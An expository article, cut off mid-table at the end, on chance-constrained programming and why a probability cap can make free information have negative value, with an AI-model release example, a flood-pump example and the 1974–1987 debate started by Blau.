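# Time inconsistency and negative value of information when decisions are bound by a probability cap

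## Probability caps and what a test is normally worth

Chance-constrained programming is a branch of mathematical optimisation for decisions under uncertainty. The decision-maker specifies a bad event, sets a maximum probability for it, and picks the option with the best expected result among those that stay within the limit. This limit is called a chance constraint, or probability cap. Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, list economics, control theory, chemical processing, water management and the operation of electric power systems among the method's uses.

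A probability cap is a simple rule for a single decision on fixed knowledge, but it can cause two problems when evidence will arrive between decisions. A plan that satisfied the cap and was the best available at the start can break the cap when its later stage comes. A free test can also give the decision-maker a lower expected benefit than no test would. Neither problem arises for someone who maximises expected utility in the textbook way, by scoring every outcome, weighting each score by its probability and taking the option with the highest total.

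### A limit on probability

The method began in the 1950s, when A. Charnes, W. W. Cooper and G. H. Symonds were helping Standard Oil of New Jersey schedule the manufacture, storage and distribution of heating oil, whose sales depended on the weather. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972) recalled in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* that the first model had been a game against nature, in which the planner prepares for the worst that a hostile opponent could do. The model fitted badly because weather is not hostile. The company's policy was to meet all demand, but a cold enough winter could produce more demand than any schedule could cover, and this had already happened several times. The planners needed a way to express a policy that would hold "almost all, but not all, the time".

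The heating-oil work appeared in 1958. In *Chance-Constrained Programming*, Charnes and Cooper (1959) set out the general method as a tool for planning over time. The planner looks for decision rules, which specify what to do in each period given what the planner has observed by then. The subject therefore included sequences of decisions, with new information arriving between them, from the beginning.

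Stripped to its parts, the problem is:

maximise expected benefit
subject to P(bad event) ≤ q

The top line is the objective, and q is the cap. Engineers tend to set a minimum probability of success instead of a maximum probability of failure, which is equivalent. Geng and Xie minimise a cost subject to P(f(x, ξ) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − ε, where x is the decision, ξ is whatever the planner cannot foresee, and f(x, ξ) ≤ 0 means that nothing has gone wrong. Their ε, the violation probability, is q above. Banks use a third form of the constraint, a limit on value at risk. The value at risk of a position, at level 1 − ε, is the smallest figure that the loss will stay at or below with probability at least 1 − ε, so a limit on it is a chance constraint.

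Suppose that winter demand for oil follows a bell curve with a mean of 100,000 barrels and a standard deviation of 20,000, and that the company caps its chance of running short at 5%. Demand has a 5% chance of exceeding the mean by more than 1.645 standard deviations, so the cap requires the company to stock at least 132,900 barrels. Because storage costs money, the cheapest permitted choice is to stock exactly that minimum.

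Few real problems reduce so neatly. Geng and Xie explain that even checking whether one candidate decision respects the cap can require an integral over many dimensions, and that the general problem is strongly NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient way to solve it. The puzzles about evidence don't depend on this difficulty, because they arise with just two options and two possible states of the world.

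Under a cap, differences in risk below q don't affect the choice, and any option above q is ruled out, however large its benefit. If both options are below q, one with a 0.09% chance of disaster beats one with a 0.01% chance if it brings slightly more benefit. An expected-utility maximiser instead trades small changes in the probability of disaster against small changes in benefit at every level of risk.

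### What evidence is worth

A person's prior is the set of probabilities they hold before seeing a piece of evidence, and their posterior is the set they hold after updating on it by Bayes's rule. Each possible result of a test leads to a posterior, and the average of these posteriors, weighted by how likely each result is, equals the prior. A person can therefore expect a test to change their probabilities, but not to raise or lower any of them on average.

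*Don't Look Now*, by Ahmed and Salow, illustrates the value of evidence with a bet on a racehorse called Red Rum, which pays a dollar if the horse wins and loses a dollar otherwise. Suppose the bettor's prior for a win is 55%. Betting is then worth 10 cents on average and not betting is worth nothing, so she bets. Now a tipster offers a free forecast. She thinks he is equally likely to predict a win or a loss, and she would put the horse's chances at 80% after a predicted win and 30% after a predicted loss, which average to 55%, as they must. She would therefore bet only if he predicts a win, in which case the bet is worth 60 cents on average. Since she gives that prediction a 50% chance, her expected gain is 30 cents with the tip and 10 cents without it, so the tip is worth 20 cents to her.

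Those 20 cents are an expected value of sample information, or EVSI, where "sample" means evidence that is only correlated with the truth. An infallible tipster would supply perfect information. The bettor would then win a dollar in the 55% of cases in which the horse wins and risk nothing in the others, for an average of 55 cents, so the expected value of perfect information, or EVPI, is 45 cents. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, gives the general definitions, which in slightly simpler notation are:

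EVPI = E[ max over a of B(a, θ) ] − max over a of E[ B(a, θ) ]

EVSI = E[ max over a of E( B(a, θ) | Y ) ] − max over a of E[ B(a, θ) ]

Here a is an action, θ the true state of the world, Y the result of the test, B the benefit and E an average over the prior. Both formulas subtract the highest benefit the decision-maker can expect by acting at once. In the first term, she picks an action after learning θ for EVPI, and after learning only Y for EVSI. Neither formula includes the price of the test. Health economists, who use these quantities to judge whether a clinical study deserves funding, subtract the cost of the study separately.

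For an expected-utility maximiser, neither quantity can be negative. The best-known proof is in a three-page note from 1967 by the statistician I. J. Good, who was answering a question the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised ten years earlier. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence if every probability is relative to some body of evidence and one based on little evidence is just as correct in its own terms. Good replied that the better-informed probability leads to better decisions on average. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea further back, through L. J. Savage's 1954 textbook and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

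For the proof, let a* be the action that is best without the test, and let e range over the test's possible results.

Σ P(e) · max over a of E[ B(a) | e ] ≥ Σ P(e) · E[ B(a*) | e ]

Σ P(e) · E[ B(a*) | e ] = E[ B(a*) ]

The left side of the first line is the decision-maker's expected payoff if she takes the test and acts on the result. The inequality holds term by term because, for each result, the best action is at least as good as a*. The second line follows because taking the test and doing a* regardless gives her the same expected payoff as not taking it. Since she can always ignore the result, the test cannot hurt. It helps if at least one result with positive probability would make another action strictly better than a*.

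Ahmed and Salow compare this to tax policy. A government that may choose a separate tax regime for each state can achieve a total income at least as high as one that must impose a single regime on the whole country, because it could always choose the same regime everywhere. Perfect information is worth at least as much as sample information for a similar reason. Someone who can fit her action to the true state does at least as well as someone who must choose a single action for all the states that a noisy result leaves open. For an expected-utility maximiser, then, EVPI ≥ EVSI ≥ 0.

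The theorem has premises that are easy to overlook because they usually hold, and Skyrms spells out several of them in *The Value of Knowledge*. The test must leave the world as it was, which lighting a match to see whether it is dry does not. The actions available afterwards must be equivalent to the ones available before. The decision-maker must also be sure that she will update her probabilities properly and then choose the best action given those probabilities. Skyrms illustrates a failure of this last premise with a compulsive loser, who learns correctly from the evidence but then picks the worst option. Such a person could have good reason to turn down free evidence.

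Ahmed and Salow add a stranger case. An unmarked clock has one hand, which can point in any of sixty directions, and a quick glance narrows its position down to the true one and its two neighbours. Two bets are on sale at 60 cents each. One pays a dollar if the position is an odd number, and the other pays a dollar if it is even. Before the observer looks, each bet has a 50% chance of winning, so neither is worth buying. Suppose the hand is at 53. The glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open, and two of the three are even, so she buys the even bet, which seems to have a two-thirds chance of winning. She loses, and would have lost wherever the hand had pointed. She can work this out in advance, so she should prefer not to look. Philosophers dispute whether evidence can behave like that, and the case depends on the observer being unable to tell exactly what her own evidence is.

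Information can have negative value for a simpler reason when a decision-maker works under a rule. Iskandar notes that information cannot have negative value for an agent who is free to ignore it, but can once policies that ignore it are ruled out. A probability cap can rule them out, depending on how one interprets the cap.

### Two readings of the same cap

Suppose the oil company will see a long-range weather forecast before it sets its stock for the winter. "At most a 5% chance of running short" could then mean two things. The limit could apply to the overall plan, with the chance of running short averaged over all possible forecasts. Or the company could have to meet the limit whichever forecast it sees, using probabilities updated on that forecast.

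Say that one autumn in five brings a forecast of severe cold. The company might plan to run a 20% risk of shortage in those years, when extra oil is expensive, and a 1% risk in the others. Its overall risk is one fifth of 20% plus four fifths of 1%, or 4.8%, which is within the limit. In a year with a cold forecast, though, the company would knowingly accept a risk four times the limit.

In symbols, let a plan d assign an action d(e) to every possible result e. The whole-plan cap, which some authors call a total-probability or ex ante constraint, requires

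Σ P(e) · P(bad event | e, d(e)) ≤ q

and the per-result cap, also known as a conditional or posterior constraint, requires

P(bad event | e, d(e)) ≤ q for every result e that can occur.

A plan that satisfies the per-result cap also satisfies the whole-plan cap, since an average of numbers that are all at most q is at most q. The reverse does not hold, as the oil company's plan shows. The two caps are identical when no evidence will arrive, which is why a rule written for a single decision seldom specifies which one applies.

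Both readings were in the literature by the mid-1960s. Charnes and Kirby (1965), in *Some Special P-Models in Chance-Constrained Programming*, studied problems in which the planner alternates between deciding and observing over n periods. In one model they computed every probability from the joint distribution of all the uncertain quantities and called the constraints "total chance constraints". In another they computed each period's probabilities conditional on what the planner had observed so far and called the constraints "conditional chance constraints". They saw that, with conditional constraints, some observations may leave the planner with no decision that meets the limit. They also let the required probability vary with what the planner had observed, so a later period need not use the number set for an earlier one.

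Charnes and Kirby treated the choice between the two as part of setting up a model. Charnes and colleagues did the same in their 1972 survey and left the statistician to decide which version suited the situation. Eisner, Kaplan and Soden (1971) instead studied the difference itself, in *Admissible Decision Rules for the E-Model of Chance-Constrained Programming*. (The E-model is the version of the method whose objective is an expected value.) They examined the possible interpretations of the probability in a chance constraint and detailed how earlier decisions and observations change the constraints on later periods. They also defined two new classes of decision rule by specifying, for each, the period-by-period constraints that support the overall probability requirement. The relation they examined, between a limit on the whole plan and the limits at each step, recurs in later arguments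 about caps and evidence.

### A model release with a free test

A developer has built an AI model and must choose between full release and limited release. There is an 8% chance that the model is dangerous, which nobody can detect from the outside; otherwise it is benign. Full release brings a benefit of 10 on the developer's scale and carries a 1% chance of catastrophe if the model is dangerous. Limited release brings 6 and carries a 0.05% chance if the model is dangerous. A benign model causes no catastrophe under either option. The benefit figures exclude the harm from a catastrophe, which the developer handles with a cap of 0.1% on the probability of catastrophe.

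Without a test, full release carries a risk of 8% × 1% = 0.08%, which is within the cap, and it brings more benefit than limited release. The developer therefore releases the model fully and expects a benefit of 10.

Now suppose someone offers the developer a free test that reveals for certain whether the model is dangerous. The developer has two options after each of the two results, so there are four possible plans.

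| Release if benign / if dangerous | Expected benefit | Overall risk of catastrophe | Whole-plan cap | Per-result cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full / full | 10 | 0.08% | Within | Broken |
| Full / limited | 9.68 | 0.004% | Within | Within |
| Limited / full | 6.32 | 0.08% | Within | Broken |
| Limited / limited | 6 | 0.004% | Within | Within |

Under the per-result cap, a "benign" result means there is no risk, so the developer releases fully for a benefit of 10. After a "dangerous" result, full release carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, ten times the cap. Limited release carries a 0.05% chance, which is within the cap, and brings a benefit of 6. The expected benefit with the test is therefore 92% × 10 + 8% × 6 = 9.68. The developer could expect 10 without the test, so the EVPI is −0.32, which means that free, perfect information leaves the developer worse off by its own measure.

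This is the negative value of information. R. A. Blau drew attention to it in 1974 with an example. *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (Charnes and Cooper, 1975) summarised the example as one in which EVPI was lower than EVSI and both were negative.

The test lowers expected benefit by 0.32, but it also cuts the overall risk of catastrophe from 0.08% to 0.004%. The calculation doesn't count that reduction because 0.08% was already acceptable under the cap. Under the per-result cap, a developer who cares only about expected benefit within the rule would therefore give up as much as 0.32 units of benefit to avoid finding out whether the model is dangerous. A developer who instead counted a catastrophe as a loss of more than about 421 units of benefit would want the test.

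The whole-plan cap removes that motive. All four plans in the table are within the limit, and the best of them is to release the model fully whatever the test shows. That plan brings 10, the same as without the test, so the EVPI is zero and the developer loses nothing by either accepting or declining the test.

But suppose the developer accepts, adopts this plan, and gets a "dangerous" result. The plan calls for full release, but the developer now applies the same 0.1% cap to the updated probabilities. Full release has a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe, which exceeds the cap, so limited release is the best remaining option. The developer therefore abandons the plan, even though the cap and the benefits haven't changed and the plan had already accounted for the 8% chance of a "dangerous" result.

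This second effect is time inconsistency, meaning that the plan that was best at the start is no longer best at a later point it can reach. A developer who foresees the reversal cannot count on the plan's original value of 10. If the cap will apply afresh once the result is known, a developer who takes the test can expect at most 9.68, as under the per-result cap.

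## Blau's 1974 example and the dispute that followed, 1974 to 1987

In the early 1970s, planners who used mathematical programming had a simple rule for limiting research spending. As *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* put it, the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is an upper bound on what any survey is worth. A company with an EVPI of $50,000 could turn down a $60,000 market study without asking how good it was.

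Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an example in which the rule breaks down. Blau, who worked at the University of North Carolina, took the basic chance-constrained model of stochastic linear programming, in which the objective and the constraints are linear and some of the numbers in them are random. He then valued information in that model as a decision theorist would, and found

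0 > EVSI > EVPI

A planner who took these figures at face value would pay to avoid a survey, and pay more to avoid learning the truth. Blau called this an apparent dilemma and suggested a resolution. The argument over his example lasted until 1987, mostly in *Management Science*, where he had published it.

### Hiring pumps under a cap

The following illustration is not Blau's, but it produces the same inequality with a single variable. A town hires flood pumps each autumn, before it knows how wet the winter will be. In nine winters out of ten it needs one pump, and in the tenth it needs 20. Each pump costs one unit of money. The council has ruled that the chance of having too few pumps may not exceed 10%. If x is the number of pumps hired and b the number needed, the council's problem is:

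minimise x
subject to P(x ≥ b) ≥ 0.9

One pump is enough with a probability of exactly 0.9, so the town hires one and pays 1.

Now suppose the town receives a perfect forecast before hiring its pumps, and the council reapplies its cap after seeing it. If the forecast is for a normal winter, the town still hires one pump. If it is for a wet winter, one pump has no chance of being enough, so the town must hire 20. The expected cost is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9. When the objective is a cost, the value of information is the expected cost without it minus the expected cost with it, so the EVPI is 1 − 2.9 = −1.9.

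An imperfect forecast raises the expected cost by less. Suppose a signal warns of half of all wet winters and never raises a false alarm. It warns the town in 5% of years, and the town then hires 20 pumps. In the other 95%, the chance of a wet winter falls from 10% to 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%, and one pump satisfies the cap. The expected cost is 0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.95, so the EVSI is −0.95. This matches Blau's inequalities, since 0 > −0.95 > −1.9. More generally, if the signal catches a share s of wet winters with no false alarms, the expected cost is 1 + 1.9s, so each improvement in the forecast leaves the town worse off by its own accounting.

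The same reasoning gives a formula for any distribution of b. Let Q(b) be the 90% quantile of b, meaning the smallest number that b stays at or below with a probability of at least 0.9. Without a forecast, the cheapest permitted choice of x is Q(b). After a forecast Y, it is Q(b | Y), the same quantile calculated from the updated probabilities. Therefore

EVSI = Q(b) − E[ Q(b | Y) ]

A perfect forecast reveals b itself, and the town then hires exactly b pumps, which gives

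EVPI = Q(b) − E[b]

Perfect information has negative value whenever the mean of b is higher than its 90% quantile, which happens when there is a small chance of a very large need. The mean of a bell curve lies in the middle, below that quantile, so the value is not negative. The heating-oil company with a 5% cap had to stock 132,900 barrels against a mean demand of 100,000, so a perfect forecast would save it 32,900 barrels on average.

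Perfect information can do only limited harm in this problem. Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's, implies that the mean of a distribution can exceed its 90% quantile by at most a third of a standard deviation. The number of pumps the town needs has a standard deviation of 5.7, so the largest possible loss for a distribution with that spread is 1.9, which equals the town's loss.

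Nearly useless evidence can cost much more than perfect information. Suppose that a poor forecaster issues a warning in half of all years, and that the chance of a wet winter is 11% after a warning and 9% otherwise. Each warning takes the town over its cap, so the town has to hire 20 pumps in those years. Its expected cost is 10.5 and the EVSI is −9.5, five times as bad as the EVPI. Blau's ordering, which puts perfect information last, is only one of the patterns that a cap can produce.

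The sign of the EVPI depends on whether the decision-maker starts within the cap. Let p be the prior probability of a wet winter. If p is at most 10%, then without a forecast the town hires one pump, and the EVPI is −19p. If p is above 10%, then without a forecast the town has to hire 20 pumps, and the EVPI is 19(1 − p). The EVPI therefore jumps from −1.9 when p is 10% to 16.91 when p is 11%. This is because a town within the cap is already allowed to hire just one pump, so evidence can only remove that option, while for a town above the cap evidence can only add it. The AI developer with the free test started within the cap.

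A forecast could also leave the town with no permitted choice. If the region had only 15 pumps for hire, the town could meet its 10% limit every year without a forecast. After a reliable forecast of a wet winter, even hiring all 15 would not meet the limit. Lorenz (2011), in *Uncertainty & Learning in Global Climate Analysis*, credits *Admissible Decision Rules for the E-Model of Chance-Constrained Programming* with first noting this problem for linear programs in general, three years before Blau, although Charnes and Kirby had seen a form of it in 1965.

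### The first reply

Charnes and Cooper answered Blau a year later with *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis*. They wrote of results that Blau "believes lead to a dilemma", without agreeing that there was one. Blau had gone on from his example to raise various philosophical objections. He related these to the contrast between Bayesian decision theory and the more classical approaches in statistics, and he connected the classical approaches with chance-constrained programming. Charnes and Cooper complained that he had only hinted at these connections and had not worked them out.

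If that complaint was fair, it weakens Blau's general case against the method but doesn't affect the inequality. One sound example is enough to show that a cap can give information negative value, even if Blau described the underlying philosophy loosely. An effective answer would have to find a mistake in the example or show that chance-constrained programming doesn't require the planner to treat information as Blau did.

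### Caps and prices

Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981) made the next, broader attack in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, which compared capped models to stochastic programming with recourse. In a recourse model, the planner makes a decision, sees what happens, and then pays to fix any problems. The planner tries to minimise the initial cost plus the expected cost of the fixes. The model rules out no option as too risky, because it treats a shortage as an added cost.

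*Chance-Constrained Equivalents of Some Stochastic Programming Problems* had shown that several problems in which a planner minimises an expected loss have equivalents with probability constraints. Hogan and his colleagues argued that the choice of model still matters, because a planner who moves from a recourse model to a capped one loses much of what made the model useful in practice. They built on the distinction between mathematical and economic equivalence in Garstka's *An economic interpretation of stochastic programs*.

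The flood pump example shows what can be lost. Suppose the council drops its cap and instead pays an emergency supplier 5 for every pump the town turns out to lack. Without a forecast, the town still hires one pump, because a second would cost 1 and save 5 in only one winter out of ten. If the town knows a wet winter is coming, it hires 20, because each pump costs 1 and saves 5. The table compares the two policies, using the signal that catches half of the wet winters as the partial forecast.

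| Forecast | Pumps hired under either policy | Chance of a shortage | Expected cost with the cap | Value of the forecast with the cap | Expected cost with emergency hire | Value of the forecast with emergency hire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10% | 1 | – | 10.5 | – |
| Partial | 20 after a warning, otherwise 1 | 5% | 1.95 | −0.95 | 6.7 | 3.8 |
| Perfect | 20 if wet, otherwise 1 | 0% | 2.9 | −1.9 | 2.9 | 7.6 |

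The town hires the same number of pumps in every situation under both policies, but a forecast has positive value under the emergency-hire policy and negative value under the cap. A perfect forecast adds 1.9 to the average bill for hiring pumps in advance and prevents an average shortage of 1.9 pumps. The prevented shortage counts 5 times as much as the added bill under the emergency-hire policy, but it isn't counted under the cap, just as the lower risk of catastrophe wasn't counted for the AI developer.

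The cap also doesn't determine what a forecast should be worth. For any emergency price r between 1 and 10, the town hires the same number of pumps as it does under the cap, but the EVPI is 1.9(r − 1), which rises from close to zero to 17.1 over that range. Someone who knows only that the council wants a 90% chance of having enough pumps, and has watched it comply for years, still can't tell how much a shortage matters to it.

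Hogan and his colleagues also reviewed the published applications of chance-constrained programming and found little evidence that people were using it with the necessary care. They concluded that it was "seriously deficient as a modeling technique" and of limited value as a computational device. Its limited computational value matters because one could otherwise defend a cap as a way to find roughly the right decision when the full recourse problem is too hard to solve.

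Charnes and Cooper (1983), in *Response to “Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming”*, replied that their critics had made a mistake in analysing their own example. They said that they were showing this "once again", presumably referring to their earlier comment on Blau. They called the example very simple and artificial, contrived for a general indictment of all chance-constrained programming. They also supplied proofs and further references, and discussed other deficiencies and ambiguities in the 1981 article. Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1984), in *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response*, answered that the criticism concerned an issue tangential to their analysis and did not affect their conclusions.

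Both sides may have had a point. The 1981 article rested on a comparison between two kinds of model and a review of how people had used one of them, and correcting one example would not invalidate either. But even a flawless example would not have shown that every use of a cap is deficient. For example, a perfect forecast is worth a great deal to the heating-oil company with or without a cap, and to the town if the chance of a wet winter is 11%.

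### A utility function in place of the cap

Probabilistic linear programs usually assume that the planner knows the probability distribution of every random quantity and so has nothing to learn about those distributions. In *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models*, Jagannathan (1985) assumed instead that the planner knows the general form of the distribution but not its parameters, and can observe a random sample before deciding. For example, a planner might know that demand follows a bell curve without knowing the mean.

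Jagannathan started with a two-stage recourse model and used Bayesian updating to turn it into a problem without random quantities. Jagannathan then derived expressions for the EVSI and for the expected net gain from sampling, which is the EVSI minus the cost of the sample. The final section of the paper gives similar results for chance-constrained models.

For the capped models, Jagannathan brought in a utility function. Lorenz describes the idea as a simple trade-off between cost and the probability of crossing the limit. A council that followed it would no longer forbid anything, and would choose the number of pumps that minimises

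x + w · P(shortage)

where w is the price it puts on a shortage of any size. Suppose that w is 100. Without a forecast, the town hires one pump, for a total of 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 11. With a perfect forecast, it never runs short and its expected total is 2.9. The EVPI is 8.1. A negative value is now impossible, since the council is minimising an expected cost and Good's proof applies.

This result left open whether Jagannathan had explained the value of information under a cap or had replaced the cap with something else. Before debate on that question peaked, LaValle returned to the original example. His 1986 paper, *On information-augmented chance-constrained programs*, compared the best achievable results of capped problems under various assumptions about what the planner will learn. The random quantities had discrete distributions, as the number of pumps does. Blau's paper and Charnes and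 Cooper's first reply had prompted the work, and Lorenz regards it as the rigorous confirmation that information can have negative value under a cap.

LaValle also discussed the whole-plan cap, which he called an ex ante constraint. A town under that constraint can ignore a forecast and keep hiring one pump every year, so the forecast cannot hurt it. With a perfect forecast, it can save money by hiring one pump when the winter will be normal and none when it will be wet. It would then have enough pumps in 90% of winters, as the council requires, at an expected cost of 0.9. The EVPI is positive, at 0.1, but the saving comes from hiring no pumps in the winters when floods are coming.

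### Three notes in 1987

Three consecutive notes in one issue of *Management Science* addressed the question of equivalence. In the first, *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”*, LaValle (1987) argued that Jagannathan had solved a different problem. Adding a utility function turns the capped problem into a Bayesian utility-maximisation problem, and LaValle maintained that the two are not equivalent. Showing that information never has negative value in the Bayesian problem therefore does not refute examples like Blau's, which concern the capped problem.

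The town's choices show one way the equivalence can fail. Under the cap, the council switches from one pump to 20 once the probability of a wet winter passes 10%. A council that instead puts a price w on a shortage switches when the probability times w exceeds 19, the cost of the extra pumps, so it needs a w of 190 to switch at 10%. If a wet winter called for only 10 pumps, the capped council would still switch at 10%, but the other council would need a w of 90 to do so. No single price reproduces the cap in both cases, because the price implied by the cap rises with the cost of complying. A council that thinks a flooded town is equally bad in both cases cannot express that view with a cap.

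In *Response*, Jagannathan (1987) defended the earlier results on a technical point. LaValle had claimed that the utility function in the 1985 paper, U(z, F1, …, Fn), must be linear in F1, which would invalidate the results on capped problems. Jagannathan gave a simple counterexample and argued that the claim depended on a result LaValle had misstated.

An example shows why linearity was worth arguing about. Let F be the probability of a shortage, and suppose that the town has already signed a contract for one pump and can't change it, so a forecast has no practical use. The chance of a shortage is 10%. After a perfect forecast it will be either 100% or zero, but still 10% on average. If the council's penalty is proportional to F, at wF, its expected penalty is 0.1w with or without the forecast, so the forecast is worth nothing, as one would expect. If the penalty is wF², the forecast raises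 the expected penalty from 0.01w to 0.1w, and the council would pay to avoid hearing a forecast it can't use. If the penalty is w√F, the forecast lowers the expected penalty from about 0.32w to 0.1w, and the council would pay to hear it.

A cap is an extreme case of a curved penalty, with no penalty up to 10% and a prohibitive one above it. With a penalty shaped like the square root, which is also non-linear, the planner never has a reason to avoid evidence, because they can expect to do at least as well by hearing it and ignoring it as by not hearing it. So a non-linear utility function may well restore a non-negative value of information, which is what Jagannathan wanted. But a planner who puts a positive value on news that nobody can act on is not maximising expected utility in the ordinary sense. Lorenz and three co-authors, who reviewed the exchange more than twenty years later, could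 not find a convincing non-linear trade-off that was still equivalent to maximising expected utility.

In the third note, *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, Nau re-examined the equivalence of the two problems and the anomalous value of information in the capped one. He used one of Jagannathan's own numerical examples to illustrate the difficulty of "explaining" the value of information within chance-constrained programming. Charnes and Cooper had dismissed their critics' example in 1983 as artificial and contrived, but nobody could accuse Jagannathan of inventing his to discredit caps, since he was trying to reconcile them with Bayesian analysis.

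### What was settled by 1987

The exchange established that Blau's inequality is a real property of problems in which the planner reapplies the cap to updated probabilities. Charnes and Cooper disputed how their critics handled particular examples, and Jagannathan showed that information never has negative value once the planner has a suitable utility function. Neither reply shows that information has a value of at least zero when the planner applies a fixed cap to each result in turn, and the pump example proves that the value can be negative.

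According to Lorenz, the problem arises because the set of permitted options changes with what the planner learns and the objective leaves out the benefit of staying within the limit. Removing either cause is enough to solve it. An ex ante constraint keeps the same plans available whatever the planner will learn, and a penalty for violations puts the missing benefit into the objective. Each remedy has a drawback that the 1987 notes did not resolve. The first allows the town to give up on preventing floods in wet winters, and the second requires the council to say how bad a flood would be, which it could avoid under a cap.

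The two sides never agreed on whether people should stop using caps. Engineers kept using them, and Lorenz cites papers from 1993 on uses including the design of polluted-aquifer clean-up and air quality management. Lorenz and his co-authors consider caps reasonable where little new information will arrive. They also accept them where nobody needs to know the value of information and the planner can adjust to new information quickly enough not to need to prepare for it.

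## Why a cap can make information unwelcome: the explanation from decision theory

The dispute over Blau's example was mostly among people who build optimisation models. In 1988 Peter Wakker, a mathematician at the University of Nijmegen, gave a more general explanation of why someone might turn down free information. He traced it to violations of the independence axiom, one of the assumptions behind expected utility theory, and a probability cap violates this axiom.

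### How a third gamble can reverse a ranking

The independence axiom concerns mixtures of gambles. Suppose someone prefers gamble X to gamble Y, and a coin toss will decide whether she gets the one she picks or some third gamble. The axiom requires her still to pick X, whatever the third gamble is and whatever the odds of the toss.

Suppose that a developer limits the probability of catastrophe to 0.1%. Option A has a risk of 0.09% and a benefit of 10, and option B has a risk of 0.01% and a benefit of 6. Both are within the cap, so the developer prefers A. Now add a 20% chance that an existing contract will force the developer to take option C, which has a risk of 0.4%. The overall risks are:

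A unless forced to take C: 0.8 × 0.09% + 0.2 × 0.4% = 0.152%

B unless forced to take C: 0.8 × 0.01% + 0.2 × 0.4% = 0.088%

Only B is now within the cap. The chance of C is the same either way, but it leaves too little room under the cap for A.

A safe third gamble can also reverse a ranking. In the release example, the developer would choose limited release if it knew the model was dangerous, but it prefers full release when there is a 92% chance that the model is benign.

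Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* describes an example that the decision analyst Howard Raiffa used in 1968 to defend the axiom. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. An orange ball wins a fixed prize, and a white ball lets the player choose between a sure million dollars and a gamble on five million. Before drawing, she announces what she will choose if she draws a white ball, and if she does draw one, she then makes her choice. Raiffa asked whether her choice should depend on the prize for an orange ball, and whether it should differ from her announcement. Someone who answers no to both questions satisfies the axiom. The capped developer can't satisfy it, because its plan depends on C, which corresponds to the prize for an orange ball.

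*How to formulate climate targets under uncertainty and anticipated future learning* (Held and Schreyer, 2020) restates the axiom as a condition on prices. Someone who satisfies it will pay the same amount to remove a unit of risk however much risk there is. A developer bound by a cap will pay nothing to reduce a risk already below the cap, but will pay whatever is needed to bring a higher risk down to it.

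A cap also violates the continuity axiom, which rules out abrupt changes of preference in response to tiny changes in probability, but this violation is not what makes information unwelcome. A developer that always minimises the risk of catastrophe and uses benefits only to break ties violates continuity but satisfies independence. In the release example, it would choose limited release without a test, for a benefit of 6 and a risk of 0.004%. With the test, it would release fully after a "benign" result, which raises the expected benefit to 9.68 at the same risk, so the test is worth 3.68. A developer can therefore give safety absolute priority and still welcome evidence. The drawback, as Held and Schreyer note, is that such a rule ignores cost whenever risk can be reduced further.

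### Wakker's argument

Good had proved that an expected-utility maximiser never has a reason to refuse free information. Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, argued for the converse, that anyone who violates independence will sometimes prefer to refuse free information and will consider the refusal fully rational.

The release example follows his argument closely. In advance, the developer prefers full release in either case (worth 10) to full release only if the model is benign (worth 9.68). But it knows that a "dangerous" result would make it switch to limited release, so taking the test amounts to choosing the plan worth 9.68. It therefore declines the test and keeps the plan worth 10.

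Wakker had to assume that the developer would foresee its later choice and could not bind itself in advance. He also assumed that the later choice would depend only on the options still open (consequentialism) and that the information would change nothing else, such as the developer's tastes. He did not assume that the developer would approve in advance of its later choice (time consistency). Time consistency is more or less equivalent to independence, which he was defending, so assuming it would have made his argument circular.

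Information can also be unwelcome because it would lead the developer to take more risk than the cap allows, as the option C example shows. Suppose the developer could find out, before choosing between A and B, whether the contract will force it to take C. If it learns that the contract won't, it will choose A, which is within the cap on its own. But seen from the start, this gives an overall risk of 0.152%, which breaks the cap. The developer would therefore rather not find out, even though acting on the information would raise the expected benefit by 3.2.

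Wakker's result shows only that there are some situations in which someone who violates independence would rather avoid information, not that they dislike all information. Sobel (1989) stressed this limit in *Commentaries on “Nonexpected utility as aversion of information”*, and Wakker agreed. The town that hires flood pumps, for example, would pay to avoid a forecast if the chance of a wet winter were 10%, but would pay to hear one if the chance were 11%.

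A cap can make even perfect information unwelcome, but many other violations of independence do not. *The Value of Perfect Information in Nonlinear Utility Theory* (Schlee, 1991) assumes consequentialism and shows that perfect information is never unwelcome when preferences satisfy a weak dominance condition. This condition requires that a gamble be at least as good overall as another if its outcome is at least as good in every state of the world. Several alternatives to expected utility satisfy it, so people who follow them may refuse imperfect information but never perfect information.

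The town's preferences violate dominance. If it knows for certain that the winter will be wet, its cap makes it prefer 20 pumps and no shortage to one pump and a shortage. Hiring 20 pumps in wet winters and one in normal winters is therefore better than hiring one pump every year if the winter is wet, and equally good if it is normal. But before the town knows which winter is coming, it prefers one pump every year, because this is cheaper and still within the cap. This is why even a perfect forecast had negative value. Schlee assumed continuous preferences, which the town doesn't have, but the step from a violation of dominance to unwelcome information doesn't require that assumption.

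### What each reading of the cap gives up

Held and Schreyer use a later paper by Wakker to split independence into three principles of choice over time. Consequentialism requires the decision-maker, once a result arrives, to ignore what would have happened after other results. Time consistency requires her to do what she planned. Context-independence requires her to rank plans the same way whether she commits before the evidence arrives or chooses afterwards. Someone who satisfies all three, and works out overall probabilities by multiplying along the branches, must satisfy independence. A developer with a cap has to give up at least one of the three principles.

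| How the developer applies the cap | What it does after a "dangerous" result | Principle given up | Effect of taking the test on expected benefit |
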